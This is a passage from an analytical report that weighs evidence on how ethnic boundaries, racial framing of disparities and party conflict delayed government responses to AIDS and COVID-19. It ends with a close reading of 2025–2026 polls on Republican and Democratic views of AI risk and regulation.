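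The boundary index did better, remaining statistically significant with language, income, epidemic size and other factors held constant, as Lieberman's theory predicts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.41 to −0.05, so the true association could be substantial or close to zero. Nattrass calls the association relatively small and ranks it sixth of the nine significant factors.

The coefficient of 0.73 for the US President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) can't be compared directly with the −0.23 for the boundary index. The 0.73 is the difference in coverage between PEPFAR's focus countries and the others, while the −0.23 is the change in coverage for each one-standard-deviation increase in the index. Thirteen of the 67 countries were focus countries, so this yes-or-no variable has a standard deviation of about 0.4. One standard deviation of PEPFAR support therefore goes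 with an increase in coverage of about 0.29 (0.73 × 0.4), which is slightly larger than the 0.23 decrease for boundaries.

These coefficients do not prove causation. Countries with strong boundaries may differ in other ways that Nattrass did not measure. Being in southern Africa had the largest coefficient, −0.89, which Nattrass says could reflect culture, weak institutions or even different strains of the virus. The American government also chose which countries to support, perhaps partly by how well it expected them to use the money. The boundary index depends partly on Lieberman's judgment, and it does not cover Russia or Ukraine, which both treated far fewer patients than their incomes would predict.

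The estimate for boundaries could also be too low. Nattrass held constant the share of government spending that went to health, so if divided societies spend less on health, the estimate leaves out that part of the harm boundaries do. Coverage in 2006 is also a late measure of the response. Until 2002 or 2003, most donors considered the drugs too expensive and too hard to administer in poor countries, so much of the earlier delay in treatment had nothing to do with ethnic politics in those countries.

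Brazil, Uganda and Namibia did much better than their circumstances predicted, and South Africa did much worse. Nattrass attributes these differences partly to political leadership. Namibia does not fit the boundary theory well, because South Africa ruled it until 1990 and imposed apartheid there too. But Namibia was also a PEPFAR focus country, so American money may have offset any harm from the boundaries.

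Nattrass's paper also includes evidence about public demand, which Lieberman's theory predicts will be weak where boundaries are strong. A 2005 survey of 18 African countries asked people whether their government should devote many more resources to AIDS, even if that left less to spend on areas such as education. In most countries, more people said yes than no. In eight, including Botswana, Malawi and Namibia, over half wanted the government to concentrate on other problems. Malawi and Namibia were among the countries that did better than predicted, while South Africa, which did worse, was not one of the eight. So governments did not simply do what their publics asked, although people may have seen less need for extra money where treatment was already expanding.

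### An experiment on race and denial

Experiments can separate cause from coincidence better than comparisons of countries can. *Does Stigmatized Social Risk Lead to Denialism?* (Dunham, Lieberman and Snell, 2016) tested whether people deny a danger when it reflects badly on their own group. In the summer of 2014, the researchers recruited 1,020 white and 926 African-American participants online and randomly assigned each to read about either AIDS or diabetes.

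Some participants read that the disease was more common among African Americans. Others read about behaviour that people might blame, such as unprotected sex with multiple partners or a diet high in sugar and fat. A third group read both, and a control group read neither. Everyone then estimated the chance that they, their families and their friends would get the disease, and answered questions about health spending and their trust in official statistics.

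The main prediction the researchers registered in advance was that African Americans who read both pieces of information would see less risk than those who read only about behaviour, because the combination would shame their group. Those who read both instead saw slightly more risk, for both diseases. The differences were too uncertain to show that the combination increased concern, but they did not support the idea that it causes denial.

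A less central result fits the theory better. White participants who read only that the disease was more common among African Americans became more confident in official statistics on race and disease, by about 8 points for both AIDS and diabetes. African Americans who read the same thing became slightly less confident, but the change was not statistically significant. Dunham and colleagues suggest that people trust information more when it reflects well on their own group.

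This result needs some caution because the detailed analysis contains 96 estimates of the texts' effects. About five would pass the 5% significance test by chance alone, and nine did. The increase in white participants' confidence accounts for two of the nine, and it was nearly the same for both diseases, which makes it more credible than an isolated result. However, the increase disappeared when the text also mentioned blameworthy behaviour, although it should have grown if stigma were driving it.

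The researchers offer several reasons why the main prediction may have failed even if the theory is right. African Americans were much more concerned about AIDS than white participants before the experiment, averaging 63 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 50. Most of this gap remained after the researchers accounted for income, education and whether people knew someone with the disease. Participants had probably heard about racial differences in health many times, so one more paragraph could not change much. The diabetes text also mentioned bad diets and too little exercise, which made white participants think that they and those close to them were more likely to get the disease, rather than distancing them from it.

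### News of racial disparities in COVID-19

COVID-19 let researchers study a disease while the public was still learning about its racial pattern. Early in the pandemic, Lieberman warned that if white Americans came to see COVID-19 as a Black epidemic, they would demand less from the government and ignore more of its advice. Canadian health authorities had decided not to collect COVID-19 data by race or ethnicity because they believed everyone should receive the same treatment. Their critics wanted figures by race, like those in the United States, to draw attention to the inequality. The SSRC essay leaves open which approach works better, since the same figures might lead some people to sympathize and others to lose interest.

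Allison Skinner-Dorkenoo, a psychologist at the University of Georgia, and colleagues studied white Americans in autumn 2020. According to the University of Georgia's *Covid's racial disparities made some white people less vigilant about the virus*, those who were more aware of the disparities feared the virus less, and the researchers also found less empathy for vulnerable people and less support for safety precautions. These associations alone don't show that awareness reduced concern, because people who worry less about a disease may remember different facts about it.

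The researchers therefore also ran an experiment in which participants read articles about the disparities. Some of the articles also explained the systemic inequalities behind them, such as Black Americans more often having jobs that expose them to the virus. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that people who read the explanation were even less concerned than those who read only about the disparities. Skinner-Dorkenoo's interpretation was that people worry less whenever they can say that a problem does not affect their group. An explanation that points to working conditions and poverty may give better-off readers more reasons to believe that the virus does not affect theirs.

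Blame plays a large part in Lieberman's theory of AIDS, but it does not seem necessary to explain this result. A reader who thinks Black Americans are dying because of unfair conditions, and so does not blame them, may still conclude that wearing a mask is less important.

Stephens-Dougan (2023), in *White Americans' Reactions to Racial Disparities in COVID-19*, found the effect in a narrower group, racially prejudiced white Americans. In a preregistered experiment with a nationally representative sample of 591 white Americans, some participants read about the disease's disproportionate effect on Black people. Among racially prejudiced participants, those who read this thought face masks less important, were more supportive of outdoor activities without social distancing, and were more likely to see stay-at-home orders as a threat to their rights. Stephens-Dougan later corrected errors in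 the article, so the corrected version is the one to use for exact effect sizes.

Allison Harell and Lieberman ran a larger experiment in August and September 2020, with 3,961 American adults. They measured how warmly participants felt towards other racial groups and told some participants about racial disparities in Covid-19, including that Black Americans were dying at 2.5 times the rate of white Americans. According to *Does highlighting COVID-19 disparities reduce or increase vaccine intentions?*, support for public health measures fell among white participants with racially biased views but rose among those with less bias.

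Opposite reactions like these partly cancel out in an average, so a public health agency that publishes figures by race might see little change in overall support even as the public becomes more divided. The same figures could also speed up action in a state where most voters sympathize and slow it down in one where most lose interest.

The results do not show that prejudice causes the loss of interest, because researchers can randomly assign who reads about disparities but not who is prejudiced. By the autumn of 2020, Republicans were less worried about the virus than Democrats and, on average, scored higher on common measures of racial resentment. Some of the apparent reaction to race may therefore be a reaction to an argument that people associated with Democrats.

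The COVID-19 studies fit Lieberman's ideas better than the earlier experiment on AIDS and diabetes does. This may be because opinions about a new disease are easier to change, as Dunham and colleagues' explanation of their own result would imply. The COVID-19 studies also tested a different part of the theory. They mostly examined indifference among people at lower risk, while the main prediction about AIDS and diabetes was denial among people at higher risk. There is now reasonable evidence for the indifference, at least among some white Americans, but very little experimental evidence for the denial.

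The experiments also recorded only what people said soon after reading a text, and nobody has shown that changes of this size in their answers delayed action by a governor or a legislature.

### When unequal harm leads to demands for action

Unequal harm can also mobilize people. Chowkwanyun (2023), in *Environmental Justice*, reviews the American movement against the concentration of pollution in poor and minority neighbourhoods. From the early 1980s, activists publicized the racial pattern and used it to demand action. In 1994, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to collect data on the unequal effects of their programmes and to reduce those effects.

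Pollution differs from AIDS in who gets the blame. People who live near a waste incinerator have done nothing shameful, and they can blame the company that runs it or the officials who approved it. So they have no reason to hide the problem, and a high rate of illness strengthens their case. We would expect this contrast if, as Lieberman argues, stigma silences people with a high risk of HIV.

Demands for action did not reliably produce it, though. Between 1993 and 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency rejected or dismissed 236 civil rights complaints about pollution and accepted only 14. Courts usually required proof that an agency intended to discriminate, which is much harder to show than unequal harm. In a study of 50 local coalitions, those with sympathetic lawmakers, support from prominent national organizations or a lawsuit succeeded more often. Activists in Augusta, Georgia, described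 the same hazards as a threat to everyone or as a particular threat to African Americans, depending on the audience.

Racial discrimination by AI systems resembles pollution more than AIDS in that its victims have no reason to feel ashamed. Lieberman's theory would therefore predict little denial among the people harmed, such as applicants whom a hiring program rejects because of race. It would still predict indifference among people who feel safe, and the COVID-19 experiments suggest that presenting an AI bill mainly as protection for Black Americans could reduce white support for it. The theory applies less to loss of control of AI, because no ethnic group has an obvious reason to think itself safe from it.

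## Party conflict and delayed COVID-19 policy

The experiments on racial disparities could not fully separate racial prejudice from party loyalty. The evidence on party is more direct because it includes the dates when governments acted. Most of it comes from the United States, where party leaders described the virus differently and their supporters came to disagree about it. Republican governors acted later than Democratic ones, and Republican voters eventually died at higher rates. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, since one can happen without causing the next.

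### Leaders and supporters diverge

In *Elusive consensus* (2020), Jon Green and colleagues studied tweets about COVID-19 by members of Congress. They measured polarization by how well a computer could identify an author's party from a tweet's text and date. Democrats wrote about the crisis more often and emphasized dangers to public health and workers, while Republicans wrote more about businesses and China. Polarization peaked in mid-February, weeks before any state closed its schools.

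President Trump gave Republicans further cues. *Pandemic Politics* (Adolph, Amano and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Trump compared COVID-19 to flu on 4 March and was still claiming on 15 March that the epidemic was under control. It also cites the political scientist Michael Tesler's finding that more Republicans had worried about Ebola under President Obama than worried about COVID-19 under Trump. Ebola infected only a handful of people in the United States, so a general tendency among conservatives to worry less about disease can hardly explain the difference.

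Republicans and Democrats already differed in their responses to COVID-19 by late March 2020. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) reports a survey of 3,000 American adults, conducted from 20 to 23 March, about their health behaviour, worries and policy preferences. Republicans saw less of a threat than Democrats, had changed their habits less and were less willing to support costly precautions. The comparison adjusts for demographic differences and where people lived.

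This order of events fits the idea that voters followed their leaders. But Republicans might also have worried less because the virus had reached fewer of the places where they lived, in ways the adjustment missed. If so, the gap should have narrowed as the virus spread. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) followed Americans from April 2020 to February 2021, using smartphone locations and 13,334 survey responses, and found that the gap did not narrow. It persisted even among people with a high risk of dying from the disease, who had the strongest reasons to find out the facts for themselves.

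### How much later Republican governors acted

Adolph and colleagues recorded when each of the fifty states announced five measures: limits on gatherings, school closures, restaurant restrictions, closures of non-essential businesses and stay-at-home orders. They tracked every state from 26 February 2020, when the country reported its first case of community transmission, to 23 March, the day before Trump began to argue for reopening the economy.

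They analysed the dates with a Cox model, which estimates the chance that a state without a measure will announce it on a given day, and how that chance varies with the governor's party, the number of cases and other factors. Because the model compares states on the same day, national news that affects them all equally does not distort the result. They then simulated how much later states would have acted, on average, if a given factor had been present in all of them.

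| Comparison | How much less likely to act on a given day | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Republican governor rather than Democratic | 49.7% | 2.04 days |
| Sparsely populated state rather than dense | 31.3% | 1.11 days |
| No neighbouring states with the measure rather than half | 26.4% (ns) | 0.94 days |
| Poorer state rather than richer | 17.4% (ns) | 0.59 days |
| 4 confirmed cases rather than 426 | 13.9% | 0.43 days |

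The density and wealth comparisons are between states a quarter of the way up the ranking and states three-quarters of the way up. As before, "ns" means not significant at the 5% level.

Party had the largest estimated effect, a delay of 2.04 days. Adolph and colleagues give this delay a 95% confidence interval of 1.89 to 2.19 days, which looks far too narrow because their interval for the daily chance of acting runs from 24% to 68% lower. The plausible range for the delay should be wide too.

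A two-day delay is very short compared with the years of delay over AIDS, but it could still matter during exponential growth. If infections grow by 8% to 26% a day, waiting two days increases their number by 17% to 59%. This calculation assumes that the measure would have stopped growth completely, but no state's measures did that immediately.

The average also leaves out measures that some states never took. By 6 April, 38 states had ordered residents to stay at home and five had only advised it. The other seven, all with Republican governors, had done neither statewide.

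The parties differed much more over when to lift restrictions. *The Pandemic Policy U-Turn* used similar methods to study the easing of restrictions after the first surge. States with a Republican governor and a majority of Trump voters began easing about 14.5 days before Democratic-led states, other things being equal. The study found no evidence that differences in state economies affected the timing, although the economy was the main public argument for reopening. Other research, cited in *Associations between governor political affiliation and COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found that the governor's party was the best predictor of whether a state required masks.

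### Separating party from place

The virus reached Seattle, San Francisco and New York first, but this does not seem to explain why Democratic states acted sooner. The number of confirmed cases had only a small effect in the Cox model, and the party difference remained after accounting for it. The difference also remained when Adolph and colleagues measured time from each state's first case. State capacity does not seem to explain it either, since adding intensive-care beds per person to the model made little difference. Adding the share of jobs in tourism or the share of children who relied on subsidized school lunches also made little difference. However, with only fifty states, the researchers added most of these factors one at a time, so a combination of them could still account for some of the gap.

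The effect of a governor's party is harder to separate from the effect of voters' own views, because Republican governors mostly lead states with many Republican voters, who were less worried about the virus in March 2020. The estimate held up when the researchers controlled for Trump's share of the 2016 vote, Fox News viewership or a measure of citizens' ideology. This suggests that the governor's party mattered in itself, but the evidence comes mainly from the few states whose governor and voters lean toward different parties.

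Some Republican governors were among the quickest to act. Ohio was the first state to adopt any of the five measures, and Ohio and Massachusetts were the first two to restrict restaurants.

Kentucky comes close to a natural experiment on how a governor's party affected COVID-19 policy. In 2019 the Democrat Andy Beshear very narrowly defeated the Republican governor, while Republicans easily won every other statewide race. *Chance elections, social distancing restrictions, and KENTUCKY's early COVID-19 experience* (Courtemanche, Garuccio and colleagues, 2021) treats Beshear's win as luck, because the same voters could easily have had a Republican governor when the virus arrived. Beshear declared an emergency as soon as the state confirmed its first case on 6 March, and closed bars and restaurants on 16 March. Neighbouring Tennessee, which also votes heavily Republican, had confirmed a case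 one day before Kentucky, but its Republican governor waited a week to declare an emergency and did not close restaurants until 22 March. The two states' voters were fairly similar, but one pair of states cannot establish a general effect.

Some evidence also suggests that governors followed public opinion. *Public Interest in Preventive Measures of Coronavirus Disease 2019* reports that governors issued stay-at-home orders later in states where people showed less interest in precautions such as hand washing and distancing. Party leaders may have shaped that interest, so party conflict could have delayed policy in this way too. If governors were mostly following voters, replacing a governor would have done little to speed up policy, but a different message from Trump might have helped a great deal.

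Local governments made up for some of the delay. Between 16 March and 2 April, 163 counties ordered people to shelter in place before their states did, according to *Creatures of the state*. These were 5% of counties but had 74.8 million residents, more than a fifth of the US population. Metropolitan counties tended to act before their states when the two differed politically. Comparisons of governors therefore overstate how long residents of a Democratic city in a Republican state waited for protection, but party also influenced when these counties acted.

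### Behaviour and deaths

Republican areas adopted COVID-19 rules later, and their residents also distanced less. *The health costs of losing political representation* cites a study of 15 million smartphones that found less physical distancing in Republican counties, which later had more infections and deaths.

The relation between party and COVID-19 deaths changed during the first year. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* divides February 2020 to February 2021 into three periods. In the first three months, the virus mainly struck Democratic-leaning cities with many international connections. From May to September 2020, Republican counties with large Hispanic and Black populations suffered most. From October, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties, even after the researchers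 adjusted for several kinds of social vulnerability.

County figures cannot show which residents died, so those who died in a Republican county may have been Democrats. *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) avoided this problem by matching individual records of 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio, all of people aged 25 or older, to 2017 voter registrations. It measured the excess death rate, the percentage by which deaths exceeded the number expected without the pandemic. If 100 members of a group would normally have died and 120 did, the group's excess death rate is 20%.

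From the start of the pandemic to the end of 2021, the excess death rate was 2.8 percentage points (15%) higher for Republicans than for Democrats. The Republican rate was not significantly higher until vaccines became available to all adults, which the researchers date to 1 May 2021. After that, it was 43% higher, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. The gap was larger in counties with low vaccination rates and came mainly from Ohio.

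The size of the gap depends on how researchers estimate expected deaths. The 2022 working paper *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reported an overall difference of 5.4 points, or 76%. In the published version, the difference in points was roughly half as large. The two sets of figures imply that the estimated Democratic excess death rate, on which the percentage is based, rose from about 7% to about 19% between versions. Both versions found that the gap appeared almost entirely after vaccines arrived.

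That timing suggests that differences in vaccination caused much of the gap, but the records did not include anyone's vaccination status or cause of death. According to Medical Economics (2023), the researchers acknowledge that party could also be a proxy for underlying illness, race or health insurance. Republicans' health may also have already been getting worse relative to Democrats'. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (2026) reports that ideology became a better predictor of Americans' health during the 2010s, though its link with mortality became consistent only after 2020. A gradual trend would not explain why the gap opened when vaccines became available, but it might explain part of the gap's size.

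Republicans and Democrats in Ohio lived under the same governor and the same rules, so a late order would have affected both groups. Comparing their deaths therefore cannot show the harm done by slow government, although these deaths are often cited as evidence of it. The comparison shows what may happen when party affects whether individuals take a precaution that the government already offers. To find out how many people died because Republican governors acted two days later, researchers would have to compare states, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of party from those of place.

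There is little evidence from outside the United States and Europe. *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024) found higher peaks of excess deaths in Brazilian municipalities that gave more votes to President Jair Bolsonaro, who dismissed the danger. A systematic review from December 2025, *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found only nine studies that met its criteria, four American and five European. All nine were cross-sectional, so they could not show whether polarization came before the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

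### Canada and Europe

Canada's parties largely agreed about COVID-19 in its first months. Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020), in *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, collected 33,142 tweets by members of the federal parliament and read the 1,260 that mentioned the disease. Members of all three main parties urged people to keep their distance and wash their hands, in roughly equal proportions, and none called the danger exaggerated.

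The public also showed little division by party. In a survey of 2,499 Canadians in early April 2020, supporters of the three parties did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or in how much they practised distancing, after adjusting for ideology and demographics. People in municipalities that voted Conservative searched for "coronavirus" on Google about as often as people in other municipalities of similar wealth and density. Ideology made some difference, with the most left-wing survey respondents averaging 0.87 on a 0-to-1 scale of perceived severity and the most right-wing averaging 0.71.

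Canada shows that a country with competing parties and a left-right divide does not have to split over an epidemic. The Canadian case does not prove that agreement among politicians caused agreement among the public, because both groups may have been reacting to the same news from Italy and New York. Merkley and colleagues also did not measure how quickly Canadian governments acted, so their study cannot show that consensus made policy faster.

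In Europe, right-wing governments sometimes acted faster than left-wing ones. Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021), in *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, compared up to 31 countries by how many confirmed cases each had when it closed its schools or imposed a national lockdown. Governments whose main party was further right, or more authoritarian and nationalist, tended to act at lower case counts. Economic ideology had no clear effect. The delay among Republican governors therefore cannot be a general result of right-wing government, and is easier to explain by what that party's leaders were telling their supporters.

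Governments acted more slowly where they were more effective and where citizens trusted each other more. If a typical government closed its schools at 100 confirmed cases, the estimates imply that a government one standard deviation more effective would have waited for nearly 300, and one in a country with trust between citizens one standard deviation higher would have waited for about 340. Countries with a separate health ministry or a doctor as health minister acted sooner. Coalitions and minority governments were no slower than others, perhaps because cabinets used emergency powers to bypass the usual negotiations.

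Toshkov and colleagues suggest that weaker governments acted at once because they knew their hospitals could not cope, while stronger ones were overconfident. Some Eastern European governments that had acted early in the spring then became overconfident and responded late to the second wave in the autumn. Governments in high-trust countries may also have expected people to follow advice without being ordered to.

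These results may partly reflect differences in testing. A capable government probably finds more of its infections, so it will have more confirmed cases than a weak government at the same stage of the epidemic. Better testing also finds the first case sooner, which affects the study's other measure, the number of days since the first confirmed case. The study examined most factors separately, adjusting only for population, and describes its results as associations. Adjusting for national income, hospital beds and the date of the first case weakened the association with government effectiveness but did not eliminate it.

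In *Why political trust and voluntary compliance have been key to government pandemic responsiveness*, Besley and Dann (2023) argue that trust helped European governments respond. The two findings are compatible if trusting citizens stayed at home before they were ordered to. A country could then reduce contact early even if it imposed a lockdown late, and a measure of policy delay based on legal orders would misjudge its response.

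The link between party ideology and the speed of European governments' COVID-19 responses is not well established. *Comparing 31 European Countries Responses to the Covid-19 Crisis* reports no significant correlation between parties' authoritarian leanings and the measures their governments took. Plümper and Neumayer, in *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, examined daily data from 26 democracies and found that political factors explained almost nothing in the first wave. In later waves, restrictions were stricter where the prime minister's party was further right and looser where several parties shared power or people trusted one another more.

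Plümper and Neumayer give two reasons why politics mattered more over time. At first, nobody knew what would work short of a strict lockdown, and voters rallied behind whoever was in office, so opposition parties had little to gain from objecting. By autumn 2020, governments had several workable options and the public was tired of restrictions, so parties could disagree without looking irresponsible. The United States was unusual because its parties were divided from the beginning.

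### Endorsements by politicians and experts

Experiments can show whether a party's endorsement changes what people support. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States in August 2020. Each participant read one of two plans, either strict rules for 18 months to keep cases down or looser rules for six months to help the economy recover.

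The researchers randomly varied who had proposed the plan: liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts including the World Health Organization. In most countries they named real people, such as Joe Biden and Donald Trump, or Fernando Haddad and Jair Bolsonaro. Participants then rated the plan and its main components from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support).

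Average support was 1.00 when the participant's own side proposed the plan, 0.99 when experts did, 0.93 when a coalition did, and 0.66 when the other side did. So people supported a plan from experts about as much as one from their own politicians, and including opponents in a coalition lowered support only slightly. A follow-up with 2,463 of the American participants found the same pattern for plans to share vaccines with other countries.

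The effect of party varied between countries, and the United States was not exceptional. Flores and colleagues measured polarization as the sum of how much each side's support rose when its own politicians proposed the plan rather than the other side's. This came to 0.63 points overall, 1.13 in Sweden, 1.05 in Italy and only 0.04 in the United Kingdom. Yet Sweden and Italy did not have the kind of party conflict over the first restrictions that the United States had. Voters in many countries may therefore divide along party lines if their leaders give them opposing cues.

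In the experiment that CU Boulder summarized in *When it comes to managing COVID, people place party over policy*, participants preferred the public health plan to the economic one by about 0.7 points, roughly twice the difference between plans from their own side and plans from the other side. Even a plan from the other side had more support than opposition on average. These results do not support the psychologist Leaf Van Boven's statement in the summary that people are "much more swayed by who the policy represents" than by its content.

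The experiment also did not test the plan without a sponsor. People supported plans from experts more than plans from opposing politicians, but the results do not show whether the experts raised support or the politicians lowered it. Either way, a government that wants broad backing could reasonably let experts or a cross-party group announce a measure. This may be harder with AI, because AI experts have divided into rival camps.

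### Were the slower governments wrong?

Most of this research assumes that acting earlier was better. Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee challenge that assumption in *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They argue that governments imposed lockdowns and long school closures without good evidence that the benefits would exceed the costs, and that experts and officials dismissed reasonable critics. They also note that Republican and Democratic states had similar death rates before vaccines arrived, although their restrictions differed considerably.

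Similar death rates do not show that the restrictions failed. The virus reached Democratic cities first, before doctors knew how to treat it, so Democratic states might have done much worse without their restrictions. In the county data, death rates were also higher in Republican areas with loose mask rules in the winter of 2020–21, before most people could get a vaccine. Wallace and colleagues' finding of no significant gap before vaccines gives Macedo and Lee little support, because it compares people who lived under the same state's restrictions and so is weak evidence about whether those restrictions worked.

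The United Kingdom's official COVID-19 inquiry came closer to the usual view in November 2025, citing modelling in which locking down a week earlier, on 16 March 2020, led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England during the first wave. It also concluded that the country might have avoided a lockdown altogether if the government had taken milder steps sooner. Party conflict doesn't explain this delay well, since the main opposition party supported the lockdown and British participants in the seven-country experiment hardly responded to party cues.

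The two accounts disagree most about long restrictions and least about early, limited ones. If Macedo and Lee are right about schools, the harmful delay came in the second half of 2020, when many Democratic-led areas were slow to reopen them. Party loyalty could have caused that delay too, because once Trump demanded that schools reopen, Democrats who agreed would have been siding with the other party's president. The 14.5-day gap between Republican and Democratic states in easing restrictions may therefore mean that Republican states eased them too early or that Democratic states eased them too late, depending on what each restriction was still achieving.

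## Party differences in American opinion on AI

Republicans and Democrats disagreed about COVID-19 within weeks of its arrival, but how much they disagree about AI depends on what pollsters ask. In polls from 2025 and 2026, the partisan gap ranges from 1 point to 65. Much of the confusion about the size of the divide comes from treating five questions as one: how concerned people are about AI, whether they think it is developing too fast, whether they want more rules, whether they trust the government to regulate it, and which party they think would handle it better.

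### Concern

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans several times since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that Republicans were at first more concerned than Democrats. In 2023, about 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2025, the figures were 50% and 51%. Pew asked members of the same panel the same question, so the gap of about 13 points really did close.

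Most Democrats and Republicans are concerned about AI, but the parties differ more on strong concern than on concern of any kind. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults in March, found that 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, while 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar difference in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

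These polls do not show whether Democrats overtook Republicans after June 2025 or already felt more strongly then, because Pew's question does not measure how strongly people feel.

The party gap also depends on which harm people are asked about. In the March Quinnipiac University poll, 59% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 78% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans expected it to reduce the number of jobs. The parties differed much more on letting the military use AI to select targets, which 72% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans opposed. Most Republicans supported it. People's views of the armed forces, and of the president who commands them, probably account for part of that 45-point gap.

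In a YouGov poll for The Economist, 22% of Americans agreed and 50% disagreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, a statement adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. People who disagreed may still worry about losing control of AI, since about 8 in 10 adults in another poll thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

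### The pace of development

In a late September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Less than four months earlier, YouGov had found a gap of 5 points, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly.

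The totals hardly differed, at 64% in September and 65% in the earlier poll. Pew had found 63% in February. So if opinion really changed over the summer, Democrats and Republicans must have moved in opposite directions.

Sampling error could also produce a difference between two polls. The margin of error that pollsters publish applies to a single percentage, and the margin for a gap is larger because both percentages may be wrong. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,066 Democrats and 669 Republicans, counting independents who lean towards a party as its supporters. If these were simple random samples, the 95% margins would be:

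- Democrats: 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 1,066) = 2.6 points
- Republicans: 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 669) = 3.8 points
- The gap: √(2.6² + 3.8²) = 4.6 points

Real polls are less precise than this because pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to match the population. AP-NORC's published margins, which account for weighting, are 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans. Combining them in the same way gives a margin of 6.4 points for the gap, so the true gap was probably between 16 and 28 points.

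YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,604 adult citizens for the earlier poll, with an overall margin of error of 3.5 points. If about a third of them belonged to each party, the margin would be about 6 points for each party and 8.6 points for the gap between them. The measured gap was 5 points, so the true gap could have been zero. But the two gaps differ by 17 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

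The answer options explain some of the difference. In the September poll, 99% of people chose "too fast", "too slow" or "about right", but only 88% chose an equivalent answer in the YouGov poll. The other 12% had no view. If we exclude them, about 77% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. This brings the Democratic figure close to September's 76%, but moves the Republican figure even further from September's 54%.

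Counting independents who lean Republican as Republicans does not explain the Republican figure either. YouGov reports independents separately, and 59% of them said AI was advancing too quickly. If leaners made up a quarter of the Republicans in the September poll, and the rest answered as Republicans had in the earlier poll, only 18% of the leaners would have said "too fast", which is hard to believe.

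Wording may have mattered more. Labow describes the September question as asking about AI technology in the United States, which could remind people of competition with other countries, a higher priority for Republicans. This might also explain why 8% answered "too slow", compared with 1% or 2% in the other two polls. The panels differ as well, since NORC recruits by random sampling and YouGov's members sign themselves up. Even YouGov's own results varied, from 71% on one question to 65% on a similar one three weeks later.

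Some of the change is probably real. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by September, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and President Trump was arguing against one. A Republican who had no firm view in June could have taken a cue from the president, and a Democrat could have reacted against it. The timing fits, but measuring how far each party moved would require a pollster to have asked the same question before and after. Because the two polls differ in so many ways, 17 points is probably an overestimate of the change.

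### Support for rules

Majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted in February and March. In the survey, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while only 8% of all respondents thought it had done too much. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% wanted more regulation.

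In a March Quinnipiac University Poll, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The party gaps in these two surveys, 24 and 29 points, are larger than those on general concern, but most Republicans and most Democrats gave the same answer. On military targeting, most Republicans and most Democrats took opposite sides. A legislator who proposes an AI rule therefore does not start with a hostile majority in either party, though Republican support is thin enough that a cue from party leaders could turn it into a minority.

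The size of the majority for regulating AI depends on the alternative a pollster offers. In a September 2026 survey of likely voters, described in Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, 64% said the government needed to regulate AI and 26% preferred to let the free market decide. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates rules for advanced AI, sponsored a poll in which the alternative was no regulation at all. AIPI's *New Polling* reports that 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails and 6% preferred no regulation. The polls covered different voters, but AIPI's question also groups people who would accept one weak rule with people who want every large model licensed.

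Other advocacy polls have tested particular rules. Voice of the People, a non-profit that promotes public consultation on federal policy, sponsored a survey based partly on bills in Congress. Its report, *Common Ground 2026* (2026), found that large majorities of both parties support a federal AI agency and government tests of AI programs that make critical decisions, such as those on hiring or health insurance claims. In nearly all the competitive states and districts surveyed, at least two-thirds of each party's supporters backed every proposal. Because the sponsor chose the proposals, the poll is better evidence that people like these rules once they are described than that people were already asking for them.

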